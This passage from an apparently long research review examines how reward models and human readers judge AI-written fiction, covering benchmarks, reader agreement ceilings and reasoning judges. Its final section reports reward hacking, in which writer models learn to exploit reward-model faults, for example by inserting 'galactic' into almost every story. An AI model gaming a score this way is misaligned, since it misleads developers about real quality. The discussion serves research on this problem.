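The percentages for fine-tuned models come from the paper, and those for prompted models are calculated from its odds ratios. The paper divides the odds of choosing the AI text by the odds of choosing the human text. Since each is the inverse of the other, the result is the square of the odds of choosing the AI text. The ratio of 0.13 for prompted models therefore means that MFA-trained readers chose the human text a little under three times as often as the AI text. The paper overstates this as an eight-fold preference.

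Experts and general readers still disagree substantially about texts from prompted models. Three experts and 19 general readers judged each of these pairs. The AI texts win about 53% of the time if every judgement counts equally, but about 42% if each group has equal weight. A reward model trained on the pooled judgements would therefore learn to score AI texts or human texts higher depending on how many experts and general readers the researchers had recruited.

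Lay judges and experts also gave different reasons for their preferences. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) found that lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, and often praised a text for being easy to follow. Experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, and how these served the meaning of the passage.

Some experts may have marked down the prompted models' texts because they recognised the style as AI, and not only because they saw faults that others missed, since clichés can reveal an AI text even in a blind test. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted texts, and the higher its score, the less likely the MFA-trained experts were to choose the text. The detector flagged only 3% of the fine-tuned texts, and this link mostly disappeared across the fine-tuned texts. But clichés are also a fault in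 themselves, and a reader can dislike them without thinking about who wrote them. In the prompted texts, they accounted for about 16% of the link between the detector's score and the experts' choices. In interviews afterwards, many of the experts who had preferred AI texts said they had lost confidence in their own judgement.

### What the person who asked wants

Everyone in these studies judged texts that someone else had requested, whereas *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) examines people who make the requests themselves. It covers 573,453 English-language ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, which users of a free public website agreed to share. A language model classified 34% of the conversations as requests for fiction, but 2% of the fiction users accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. When Gupta and colleagues counted only one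 conversation per user, the share classified as requests for fiction fell to 7.1%.

About half of the fiction requests were for fan fiction, and over a quarter were sexually explicit. They were also long and specific. The median opening request was 103 words long, whereas researchers often test models with a single line. One user wrote 182 words about a news editor called Meredith Lexington who travels back to the 1990s to prevent her parents' forced marriage. The request includes the name of her mother's school, the identity of the murderer in a subplot and a scarf that Meredith buys at the market. The user came back to this story dozens of times, changing small details such as whether the scarf is magical.

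Among users with at least two fiction conversations, about 42% of the average user's requests repeated or nearly repeated an earlier one. For the most active 2%, the figure was 69%. Gupta and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't always treat predictability as a fault, because many users ask for familiar plots and happy endings. A rubric that rewards originality would mark down the reunion between Meredith and her teenage mother, and an MFA-trained reader probably would too, even though the person who asked for it may have wanted exactly that scene.

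The study is good evidence that some users want things that expert readers don't value, but it draws on their requests and doesn't measure how satisfied they were. Someone who asks for the same story thirteen times in a row might be enjoying the variations or might be dissatisfied with all of them. Gupta and colleagues think that enjoyment explains many of these cases, but acknowledge that they can't tell from the conversations. The users were also anonymous, probably more technically minded than most, and talking to models that are now old.

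The person who requests a story may also want something different from the person who reads it. A parent who asks for a children's ghost story may want something short that ends calmly, while the child wants to be frightened.

### Agreement among experts as a measure of creativity

Psychologists faced the problem of whose judgement to use long before language models could write stories. In 1982, Teresa Amabile proposed that a work is creative to the extent that people who know the field, such as poets for poems, independently agree that it is. Her procedure, the consensual assessment technique, is still widely used, and *Random Forest Predicts Human Ratings of Creative Stories* calls it a "gold standard".

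Researchers give a group of people the same open-ended task, such as writing a short poem. Experienced judges, each working alone, then rate all the results in random order. *A Decision Tree Based Methodology for Evaluating Creativity in Engineering Design* explains that the judges compare the works with one another, not with an outside standard. The judges also rate qualities such as technical skill and aesthetic appeal so that the researchers can separate these from creativity.

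The judges get no rubric. As Jeffries (2012) points out in *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique*, they may not know why a work is creative, but their agreement that it is creative is enough. This is almost the opposite of using query-specific criteria. "Emotional depth" was a poor criterion for the poem to the grandmother because it gave the judge nothing to check, but under Amabile's approach it would be a good criterion if independent judges rated the poem similarly on it.

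Whether judges agree about creative writing depends on who the judges are and what they are rating. Thirteen experts who rated 103 stories, 103 personal narratives and 102 poems by American eighth-graders agreed very well. But when 10 experts and 106 non-experts rated 205 poems, the non-experts were inconsistent with one another and their ratings did not match the experts'. This is a problem for researchers who replace experts with cheaper readers.

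Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Relationships among creativity indices*, five teachers and other experts rated haiku by undergraduates on the themes "crocus" and "spring breeze". Their ratings agreed so poorly that the researchers left them out of the analysis. The reliability of the five judges' average was below 0.20, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A standard formula shows how little a single judge's rating was worth. If single ratings have reliability *r*, the average of *k* judges has reliability

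$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

For *R*₅ to be below 0.20, *r* must be below 0.05. By the same formula, if each of 13 judges had a reliability of only 0.4, their average would have a reliability of 0.90. A study with a large panel can therefore report excellent reliability even though any one of its judges would be a poor predictor of the others' judgments.

Judges also agree more easily when the works differ a lot, and a school class's poems usually differ far more than one writer model's poems for the same query. Judges may agree just because they share a habit, such as a dislike of adverbs learned from the same teachers. Amabile's technique defines creativity as the consensus of a field, so it cannot show that the field is wrong.

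### How often can a model match a reader?

Imperfect agreement between readers limits how well any reward model can predict them. Suppose that for every pair of texts, most readers prefer one, and each reader picks it with probability *q*. Two readers agree if both pick the majority's text or both pick the other, so their agreement rate is

$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

Solving for *q*, with *q* at least one half, gives

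$$q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

If two readers agree on 68% of pairs, then *q* = (1 + √0.36)/2 = 0.80. A model does best by always picking the majority's text, which matches a randomly chosen reader's choice 80% of the time, while the other text matches it only 20% of the time. A model that agrees with readers on 78% of such pairs therefore has almost nothing left to learn about the average reader, although 78% looks mediocre.

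In practice, *q* varies because some pairs are easy and others are close, so 80% is an upper bound on the ceiling. As an extreme case, suppose that all readers agree on 36% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 64%. Two readers would still agree on 36% + 32% = 68% of pairs. But a perfect model would also match a reader only 68% of the time, since it can do no better than chance on the random pairs. In general, the ceiling lies between *a* and the *q* from the formula, so if readers agree on 68% of pairs, the ceiling is between 68% and 80%.

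Many studies report Fleiss' kappa instead of *a*. Kappa (κ) measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If chance agreement is 50%, then κ = 2*a* − 1 and the upper bound becomes (1 + √κ)/2. Applied to the judgements of writing quality that Chakrabarty and colleagues collected, this gives:

| Readers | AI texts in the pairs | κ | Upper bound on matching one reader |
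|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | Prompted | 0.41 | 82% |
| MFA-trained | Fine-tuned | 0.67 | 91% |
| General | Prompted | 0.08 | 64% |
| General | Fine-tuned | 0.12 | 67% |

These bounds are rough, because chance agreement can exceed 50% when a group favours one kind of text. Even so, the two groups differ greatly. A reward model could learn a good deal about what an individual expert will choose, but it could match an individual general reader only about two times in three. General readers did have a preference as a group, choosing the fine-tuned models' texts 70% of the time, but they agreed very little about which pairs were the exceptions.

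The formula assumes that readers must choose one of the two texts, so it doesn't work for studies that allow ties. In *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), five readers each compared 45 pairs of drama scripts and could call a tie. They agreed with one another 52% of the time. With three possible answers, chance would give about 40%, so κ was only 0.20. Agreement was this low even though three of the five readers worked in short drama.

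A panel's majority vote is easier to predict than one reader's choice, because individual quirks partly cancel out. With *q* = 0.80 for every pair, the majority of five independent readers picks the generally preferred text 94% of the time, so a model could match the panel at most that often. Adding readers doesn't make a pair easier to predict if opinion on it is evenly split. In the extreme case above, a model could still match a panel of five in at most 68% of pairs.

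Majority votes also make a group's preference look stronger. Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that experts preferred human writing to prompted models' writing in 82.7% of cases, but the odds ratio in the earlier paper implies that they did so in about 73% of individual judgements. The 82.7% figure probably counts each pair once, by the majority vote of its three expert readers, since it corresponds to 124 of the 150 pairs.

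An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whose preferences it was measured against. AC-GenRM's 80.7% on LitBench is agreement with votes by many Reddit users, so the ceiling for a single reader doesn't apply to it. The same rate of agreement with a single annotator's choices could be close to the best possible.

### Scores for particular readers

The ceiling applies to a model with no information about the reader. Suppose 60% of readers like ornate poems, 40% like plain ones, and each reader picks the kind they like 90% of the time. The ornate poem then gets 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of the choices. The best single score for all readers always favours the ornate poem and so matches 58% of choices, while a model given each reader's taste can match 90%.

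A scalar reward model trained on these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula would score the ornate poem log(58/42), or about 0.32, above the plain one. This gap looks like a weak shared preference, although it comes from two groups with strong and opposite preferences. Training a writer model on this score would push it towards ornate poems for everyone.

Marco and colleagues tried to recover such differences from existing data. They took 1,471 stories and synopses with ratings from 101 readers, including critics, students and lay readers, and measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary, coherence and changes in mood. They start from the idea that reader *j* gives text *i* a value of

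$$U_j(x_i) = \sum_{f} w_{jf}\, x_{if}$$

where *x*_if is the amount of feature *f* in the text and *w*_jf is how much the reader cares about it. This resembles the weighted average of a rubric, except that every reader has their own weights. In practice, they trained a separate classifier for each reader to predict which of two texts the reader had rated higher, because a method that allows features to interact worked better than a simple sum. They then grouped the readers by which features the classifiers relied on most.

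The readers fell into two groups. The first, mostly lay readers, cared about readability and rich language. The second, mostly experts, cared more about how themes developed, how varied the rhetoric was and how feeling changed through the story. This fits the reasons that lay and expert judges gave Chakrabarty and Dhillon, and it suggests that disagreement between readers partly reflects differences in taste, not just noise.

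However, the 101 readers come from five separate studies, and the critics and lay readers rated different texts on different scales, so some of the difference between the groups could reflect what they read or what the researchers asked them. Many readers also rated only a few texts, and the 17 features leave out things that experts care about, such as how a story frames its narration or alludes to other works.

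Group scores may be a practical compromise. A developer could train one reward model for general readers and another for trained writers, or tell a single model which audience to judge for. This needs far less data per person than individual scores, and it makes the choice of audience explicit. Someone still has to decide which score to use when a query doesn't mention an audience. Averaging the two would again require deciding how much weight to give each group, and accepting only texts that both groups like could exclude the texts that either group likes best.

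A separate score for each user would come closest to measuring how satisfied that user is, but it could also narrow what they read. The most prolific user in Gupta and colleagues' data started nearly the same fan story, about a schoolgirl who goes into labour in her clubroom, thousands of times. A reward model fitted to this user's history would probably score more versions of that story highly. Gupta and colleagues worry about readers no longer encountering another person's imagination in fiction, and rewarding a writer model for matching one reader's past choices would encourage this.

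## How well reward models predict human choices between texts

WritingBench's critic picked the text that people preferred in 83% of pairs, but most of that benchmark isn't creative writing. Agreement with people is mostly lower in tests with more creative writing, and it depends heavily on who wrote the texts and who chose between them.

### LitBench: stories with Reddit votes

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026), the source of most of AC-GenRM's training pairs, contains 43,827 pairs of stories for training and 2,480 for testing. The stories come from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to each other's prompts and readers vote for the ones they like. Both stories in a pair respond to the same prompt, and the one with more votes counts as preferred.

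Fein and colleagues removed stories with fewer than 10 votes, fewer than 50 words or more than 2,048 tokens. Raw vote counts would make poor labels because they also depend on how many people saw each story, so the researchers kept a pair only if the winner had appeared later than the loser and led by at least 25% of its own votes. Suppose one story appears at noon and gets 40 votes, and another appears that evening and gets 100. The evening story had less time to collect votes, so its lead probably reflects readers' preference. If the noon story had won, the extra hours could explain its lead.

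In 65% of the pairs that passed these filters, the preferred story was the longer one. Fein and colleagues sorted the pairs by length difference and removed some until the preferred story was equally likely to be shorter or longer. A model that always picks the longer story would therefore be right only about half the time.

Training on the 43,827 fully filtered pairs gave better results than training on either of two larger, less filtered sets. A small scalar model trained on 395,000 pairs chosen without regard to posting time reached only 65% on the test pairs. Another, trained on 1.03 million pairs that met the posting-time rule but had no correction for length, reached 70% and usually picked the longer story.

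All test stories date from 2023 or later and all training stories from before then, so the two sets don't overlap. The main results were:

| Model | Agreement with votes |
|---|---|
| Scalar reward model trained on LitBench (Llama, 8B) | 78% |
| Generative reward model trained to output only a verdict (Qwen, 7B) | 78% |
| Generative reward model trained to reason first | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, untrained judge | 73% |
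| DeepSeek-R1, untrained judge | 71% |
| GPT-4.1, untrained judge | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained judge | 58% |

"Untrained" here means the judge had no extra training on LitBench. With 2,480 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the trained models' lead over Claude is probably real. The judges were also tested under fairly favorable conditions. They saw each pair in both orders, and Fein and colleagues chose the best of several prompts for each model family. In some of those prompts, the researchers asked directly which story would get more Reddit votes.

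The votes contain information about the writing. Fein and colleagues trained a small network to find 32 features that distinguish the preferred story from the other one, then predicted the votes from these features alone. The predictions were correct for 61.2% of pairs. Detailed inner thoughts, self-referential storytelling and dark humour counted in a story's favour, while sustained first-person narration counted against it. But 61% is closer to chance than to the larger models' 78%, so most of what those models learned remains unexplained. Some of it could be specific to the tastes of Reddit's users. The preprint of *LitBench* (2025) notes that they are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged.

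### From 78% on Reddit to 57% on AI stories

When a reward model is used to train a writer model, it scores that model's stories, not Reddit users' stories. To test this use, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 LitBench queries. They ranked the stories with their best scalar model and showed the top and bottom story for each query to 46 crowd-workers in the US and UK, with 10 to 13 workers judging each pair. According to the preprint, the workers chose the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked story 41% of the time. The published version gives 56.4% and 43.6%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on the same task.

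Part of the drop from 78% comes from a change in what is counted. The 78% is agreement with the total votes of many readers, whereas the 57% is a share of individual choices, which are harder to predict. If each worker had a 57% chance of choosing the top story in every pair, the majority of a panel of 11 would choose it 68% of the time. On that assumption, combining the crowd-workers' choices in this way would remove about half of the drop.

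In another respect, the new test should have been easier, because it compares the model's top and bottom picks from 64 stories, and most LitBench pairs are less extreme. If the scalar model ranked AI stories as well as it ranks Reddit stories, its top pick would be better than its bottom one more than 99% of the time, according to a rough calculation that assumes normally distributed scores and qualities. So either the model ranks AI stories much less accurately, or 64 stories by the same two models differ so little that readers have little preference among them. Both are probably true to some extent.

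The best evidence that AI prose itself causes trouble comes from a different benchmark. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, combined five sets of human judgements into the Writing Quality Benchmark, which has 4,729 pairs. Fein and colleagues later tested their best LitBench-trained model on it, with slightly different pair counts:

| Part of the benchmark | Texts compared | Who chose | Pairs | Agreement |
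|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style Mimic | Human with human | Experts | 301 | 66.8% |
| LM Arena | AI with AI | Crowd | 1,959 | 53.8% |
| Synthetic Mirror | AI with human | Experts | 1,122 | 50.2% |
| LAMP-test | AI with AI, AI with human | Experts | 1,210 | 47.8% |
| Art or Artifice | AI with AI, AI with human | Experts | 144 | 47.2% |

The model did reasonably well only on Style Mimic, where people had written both texts. The type of judge can't explain this, because experts labeled Style Mimic and also three of the parts on which the model did no better than guessing. Style Mimic has only 301 pairs, but the model scored at least 13 points higher on it than on any other part, and the margin of error is about 5 points. A model can learn what readers like in human stories and still be almost useless for comparing AI texts, which is what it is used for in training.

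Models can learn to judge AI prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained scorers on 1,000 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited. Each example paired the original with the edited version, which was treated as better, and included quality scores from 1 to 10 for both texts. The best scorer agreed with people on 74% of the benchmark. GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-R1 and the general reward model Skywork-Reward-8B were near chance, and the language models did particularly badly when one text was by a person and the other by an AI.

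This suggests that 1,000 expert edits are more useful than 43,827 pairs of Reddit stories for training a model to judge AI prose. But some of the advantage may come from learning to detect AI text, since every rejected paragraph in training was unedited AI text. A model that gave AI-sounding text lower scores would do well when only one of the two texts is human-written, whether or not it could judge between two good human texts. LAMP-test also comes from the same collection as the training data.

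In a more direct test, Chakrabarty and colleagues had a model produce several revisions of AI drafts in fiction, non-fiction and marketing, and nine experienced writers compared the results. The writers agreed with the scorer's preferences 66% of the time, and 72.2% when its scores differed by more than one point. Both rates are higher than the 57% for LitBench's scalar model, although the texts and judges were different.

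### WritingPreferenceBench: trained annotators instead of votes

Votes and edits are indirect signs of what people prefer. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, paid trained annotators to score texts and used the scores to build WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of texts (1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese). They aimed to remove pairs in which one text has an obvious error, so that the remaining pairs would differ only in creativity, style and emotional effect.

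Two creative writing instructors drafted short outlines for queries in 51 categories, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded them into full queries. One query asks for a poem about an old refrigerator that no longer cools and now serves as a cupboard in a grandmother's kitchen. Twenty language models each answered every query five times. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses because they contained serious grammatical errors or factual errors, or ignored the query.

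Eleven annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, trained for eight hours before scoring the remaining texts. A score of 3 meant a text was creative enough to publish, 2 that it was competent but predictable, 1 that it was formulaic or flawed, and 0 that it was unusable. Ying and colleagues kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too far apart.

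The filters only partly worked. The paper describes the pairs as length-matched, but preferred English texts average 1,450 words and rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792, so a few very long texts account for much of the difference. Without a baseline that always picks the longer text, it is hard to know how much length helps models pick the preferred one. In Chinese, the typical rejected text scored 1, a level that includes awkward word choice and answering in the wrong language. Many Chinese pairs may therefore contrast good writing with flawed writing, rather than two competent texts that differ in style. The benchmark also covers texts outside creative writing, such as meeting minutes, product manuals and CVs.

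Ying and colleagues tested 21 models:

| Type of model | Models | Lowest and highest result | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward models | 4 | 46.8% to 62.6% | 52.7% |
| Untrained judges | 14 | 42.0% to 68.7% | 53.9% |
| Generative reward models | 3 | 50.3% to 81.8% | 64.6% |

Each model has one result for English and one for Chinese. The abstract compares the scalar models' average of 52.7% with 81.8% for generative models, but 81.8% is the English result of a single model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. The six results for generative models average about 64.6%, which reduces their advantage over the scalar models from 29 points to 12.

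The paper also calls the scalar models' results indistinguishable from chance, which is true of some of them but not all. RM-Mistral-7B agreed with the annotators on 62.6% of the 1,200 English pairs, where random guessing would rarely score more than 3 points away from 50%. A generative model with twice as many parameters scored 62.5% on the same pairs.

The results for one of the four scalar models also seem to be wrong. AceMath-7B, a reward model for mathematics, and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, a much larger general one, have identical English results in seven of eight genres. In the eighth they score 48.0% and 49.0%, yet their reported averages and standard deviations are the same. Two unrelated models are very unlikely to produce such results, so at least one row is probably a copying error. This weakens the paper's claim that a 27-billion-parameter scalar model is no better than smaller ones.

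### Do the scores really swing between genres?

AceMath-7B scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry, and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B scored 81.8% on the same genre. The paper's abstract gives these two scores as the range for individual models across genres, though no single model has both. The paper concludes that the models have learned fragile rules for each genre and no general sense of good writing.

The Chinese poetry sample is also very small. Twenty of the 21 models have Chinese poetry scores that match a multiple of one eleventh, such as 18.2%, 27.3%, 54.5% and 81.8%. The benchmark therefore probably has about eleven pairs of Chinese poems, and a score of 18.2% means 2 right out of 11. The 95% confidence interval for that score runs from 2% to 52%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. A model that guessed would get 2 or fewer right, or 9 or more, about 6.5% of the time, so one or two such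 results among 21 guessing models would be normal.

Other figures in the paper support this inference. The English poetry scores are nearly all multiples of 4%, which suggests 25 pairs. With 11 Chinese pairs, the total would be 36, close to the paper's average of 35.3 per category. The paper also states that each category has at least 20 pairs in each language, but 51 categories would then need at least 1,020 Chinese pairs, and there are only 600.

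Genre may still have an effect. By the same reasoning, poetry, scripts and role-playing make up only about 77 of the English pairs, so the other five genres average roughly 225 each. DeepSeek-R1 scored 61.7% on promotional writing and 40.8% on fiction, a gap that is probably too large to be chance with samples of that size. On English scripts, thirteen of the fourteen untrained judges scored below 50%, so they may share a preference that the annotators didn't have. But they all judged the same 23 or so pairs, so a few unusual scripts could have lowered all their scores.

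### Newer judges on the same kind of pairs

The untrained judges in WritingPreferenceBench include Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, which are no longer recent. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, June 2026) introduced LongJudgeBench, which tests judges on long documents. Its creative-writing part is a sample of 526 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench.

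Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and its accuracy is the average of the two. A judge that changes its verdict when the order changes is right once and wrong once, so that pair contributes 50%. If *A* is the accuracy and *i* is the share of reversed verdicts, the accuracy on the remaining pairs is

$$A_{\text{stable}} = \frac{A - i/2}{1 - i}$$

This assumes that the judge always picks one of the two texts. The last column of the table applies the formula to the published figures:

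| Judge | No rubric | With rubric | Verdicts reversed | Accuracy when verdict is stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 63.9% | 63.7% | 21.3% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 61.6% | 60.7% | 16.0% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 57.8% | 17.9% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 58.6% | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 55.7% | 10.6% | 57% |
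| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 57.2% | 46.0% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 50.8% | 78.7% | 55% |

The newer judges did no better than the best older ones. No judge reached 65% accuracy. With 526 pairs, the accuracies have a margin of error of about 4 points, so the order of the middle rows is unreliable. Giving the judges a rubric for the task helped only GPT-5.2.

Models with similar accuracy can have different problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reversed most of its verdicts when the two texts swapped places, but the verdicts that stayed the same agreed with the annotators about 72% of the time. A developer could use the model by discarding the contradictory verdicts, although that would leave only 38% of the pairs. Kimi-K2.6 almost never contradicted itself, yet it agreed with the annotators only 57% of the time. Its preferences seem to be steady but different from the annotators', so repeating the comparison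 wouldn't help.

None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, so the results for untrained judges may already understate what is possible.

### Newer reward models and old pairs

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, published in October 2026, provide more recent results for trained reward models. They tested six public reward models and several of their own on LitBench and on the LM Arena part of the Writing Quality Benchmark, where a crowd chose between responses by chatbots. The table shows a selection, with Fein and colleagues' own result for comparison:

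| Model | LitBench | LM Arena part |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar model trained only on LitBench | 78% | 53.8% |
| UltraRM-13B | 69.8% | 59.1% |
| RM-R1-14B | 65.1% | 58.9% |
| CE-RM-4B | 57.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 62.8% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with EnGRICH | 65.7% | 61.2% |
| Gemma3-12B, before training | 67.0% | 59.6% |
| Gemma3-12B, trained with EnGRICH | 69.6% | 65.2% |

The other three public models, GRAM-Qwen3-4B, GRAM-R²-3B and UniRRM-14B, scored between 62% and 63% on LitBench and between 55% and 59% on the LM Arena part.

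General benchmarks are a poor guide to these results. UltraRM-13B was the weakest of the six public models on RM-Bench but the best on LitBench. CE-RM-4B did well on general tests, and when Hu and colleagues used it for training, creative writing improved greatly, as measured by a language model. Yet it was the worst of the six on LitBench, and even an ordinary Qwen3-4B without reward training agreed with Reddit's voters more often. One possible explanation is that human readers would not have noticed the improvement from training with CE-RM. Another is that the qualities that raise a small model's writing from poor to decent differ from those that separate two popular Reddit stories.

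Training data explains the differences between the models better than size does. The scalar model trained only on LitBench is far ahead on LitBench but close to chance on the LM Arena part. EnGRICH's training mixture has 60,000 pairs, 6,000 of them from LitBench, and its larger model does fairly well on both. A reward model's LitBench score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many Reddit stories the model trained on.

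### Does reasoning before the verdict help?

The two main benchmarks seem to contradict each other on whether reasoning makes reward models more accurate. In LitBench, generative reward models that explained themselves before choosing were less accurate than those that simply chose. In WritingPreferenceBench, the generative models that reasoned first did best, and Ying and colleagues suggest that judging creative quality may require written reasoning.

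LitBench has the cleaner comparison because Fein and colleagues trained the same base models on the same pairs, with and without explanations. Adding explanations lowered accuracy from 78% to 72%. Larger models lost less accuracy, reaching up to 74% with explanations.

In WritingPreferenceBench, the scalar and generative models differ in their base models and training data as well as in whether they reason. All three generative models belong to one family, RM-R1, and they vary a great deal:

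| RM-R1 version | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Built on a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 50.3% | 56.8% |
| Built on a 14B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 62.6% | 62.5% |
| Built on Qwen2.5-7B | 73.3% | 81.8% |

The two 7-billion-parameter versions both reason before giving a verdict, but one beats the other by 23 points in Chinese and 25 in English, so something other than the presence of reasoning must explain the gap. A model that reasons can do very well on these pairs, but these results don't show that reasoning is the cause.

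Ying and colleagues found no such advantage among untrained judges. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which answers without extended reasoning, scored 68.7%. This comparison is also between different models, so the gap may not be due to reasoning. LongJudgeBench made a fairer comparison by testing Qwen3-32B on the same pairs with its reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 61.6% to 63.9%, a gain that could be due to chance.

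One possible explanation for the conflict is that LitBench trained its reward models to imitate explanations by GPT-4.1, which agreed with Reddit's voters only 70% of the time when it judged the stories itself. A model that could reach 78% without the explanations fell to about GPT-4.1's level when trained on them. Fein and colleagues also found that most features they measured in judges' explanations barely predicted whether the verdict was right, although judges that discussed the plot were right more often.

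A fluent explanation can support almost any choice. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe a language model that compared a passage by Annie Ernaux, the 2022 Nobel laureate in literature, with an AI version of the same restaurant scene. The model preferred the AI version and praised its clarity, emotional depth, imagery and pacing. An expert could have used the same reasonable criteria to argue for Ernaux.

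Training by reinforcement can make this worse if it rewards only the verdict. With two texts to choose from, a model with a worthless explanation is still right half the time, and each lucky guess strengthens the explanation that came before it. EnGRICH tries to prevent this by also scoring the explanation. It uses 12,000 pairs for which people had written down their reasons. From these, one model learns to list the points that a good explanation should cover, and another checks which of them the reward model's explanation gets right (*m*), leaves out (*u*) or gets wrong (*e*). The explanation's score is

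$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

If an explanation gets two points right, misses one and gets one wrong, *q* is 4/7, or 0.57. A wrong point lowers *q* more than a missing one. A correct verdict earns 1 plus a multiple of *q*, and a wrong verdict earns nothing, however good the explanation.

When Li and colleagues removed the reward for good explanations, the Gemma model's accuracy fell from 69.6% to 67.2% on LitBench and from 65.2% to 62.1% on the LM Arena part. On a general test set, the share of correct verdicts with unreliable explanations rose from 17% to 26%. Simply imitating the human explanations lowered Gemma's LitBench accuracy from 67.0% to 63.8% and Qwen's from 62.8% to 60.5%. This resembles the result in LitBench, but the imitation runs used no LitBench pairs, which may partly explain the drop.

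The type of label could also matter. WritingPreferenceBench's annotators scored texts against written standards for each genre, much as some models list criteria and then apply them. Reddit users have no such standards to follow and may vote for a story simply because they found the ending funny. If so, reasoning would help predict the annotators' scores but not Reddit votes. AC-GenRM is a partial counterexample because it uses written criteria and still predicts Reddit votes well, but its judge doesn't have to output a justification for its choice.

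The origin of the reasoning seems to be the best-supported explanation. Imitated explanations lowered accuracy in both LitBench and EnGRICH, while rewarding accurate ones raised it. The storytelling reward model in *Rewarding Creativity* fits this too, since it imitated only explanations that had led to the right verdict. But every model in EnGRICH writes an explanation, so the experiment shows that good explanations are better than bad ones but doesn't test whether they are better than none. Settling the question would require training three versions of one base model on the same pairs, with no reasoning, imitated reasoning and rewarded reasoning, and testing each on both votes and annotators' scores.

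Better explanations may also make a reward model more useful for training. Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter writer model with different versions of the Gemma reward model and tested it on the creative-writing part of ArenaHard. It scored 15.2 before training, 19.2 with a reward model trained only on correct verdicts, and 21.4 with EnGRICH. GPT-5.5 judged the responses, so the gain has yet to be confirmed with human readers.

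## What happens to the score when a model is trained to raise it

Agreement rates describe how well a reward model judges existing texts. Training a model to raise the score makes it more likely to produce new texts that score highly, whether they are good or the reward model has misjudged them. Over-optimisation is training that keeps raising the score while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. Many papers use the term "reward hacking" for exploiting this gap between score and quality.

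An error too rare to matter much in a test can still decide the outcome of training. Suppose a reward model for poems to a grandmother has one fault: it always scores a poem that compares memories to moths above one that doesn't, though readers have no preference. At the start of training, 5% of the writer model's poems contain moths, so only 9.5% of random pairs have them in exactly one poem. The reward model agrees with readers on half of those pairs by chance. If it agrees with them on 83% of all other pairs, its overall agreement rate is 80%, and removing the fault would add only 3 points.

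Now suppose that the writer model produces poems in groups of eight and, in each round, learns to write like the top-scoring poem of each group. At the start, a third of the groups contain at least one moth poem, and in those groups a moth poem always wins. If the reward model stays right in 83% of the other pairs, this happens:

| Rounds of training | Poems with moths | Agreement rate on pairs of new poems |
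|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 80% |
| 1 | 34% | 68% |
| 2 | 96% | 81% |
| 3 | Nearly 100% | 83% |

Real training moves in much smaller steps but selects in the same way. The agreement rate dips as moths become more common in the poems, then recovers once every new poem has them, because the fault no longer affects comparisons between new poems. A developer who then tests the reward model on the writer model's latest poems will find nothing wrong. The fault shows up only in comparisons with older poems, because the reward model ranks every poem with moths above every poem without them, however good the older poem is.

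A reward model that favors unnecessary images does little harm if training adds only one per poem. The harm is much greater if a second and third image keep raising the score, or if the reward model has dozens of such faults.

### When the score rises and the writing doesn't

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation in 2022. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), they found that optimising against a learned reward model beyond a certain point lowers the reward from a "gold" reward model, a second scorer that stands in for true quality.

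Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in stories in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter writer model for 200 steps on LitBench's queries, with a scalar reward model trained on LitBench as the only reward. The reward kept rising, but the writer model's score on EQ-Bench Creative Writing, where another language model marks the stories, peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. That drop doesn't prove that human readers would like the later stories less, but the stories also became visibly repetitive. By the end, almost all of them contained the word "galactic", regardless of the query.

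Written criteria don't prevent this. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. One judge decided which criteria a response met, and its verdicts set the reward. Every 25 steps, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the model's responses against the same rubrics. The table shows how many of the criteria newly credited by the training judge all three of these models rejected:

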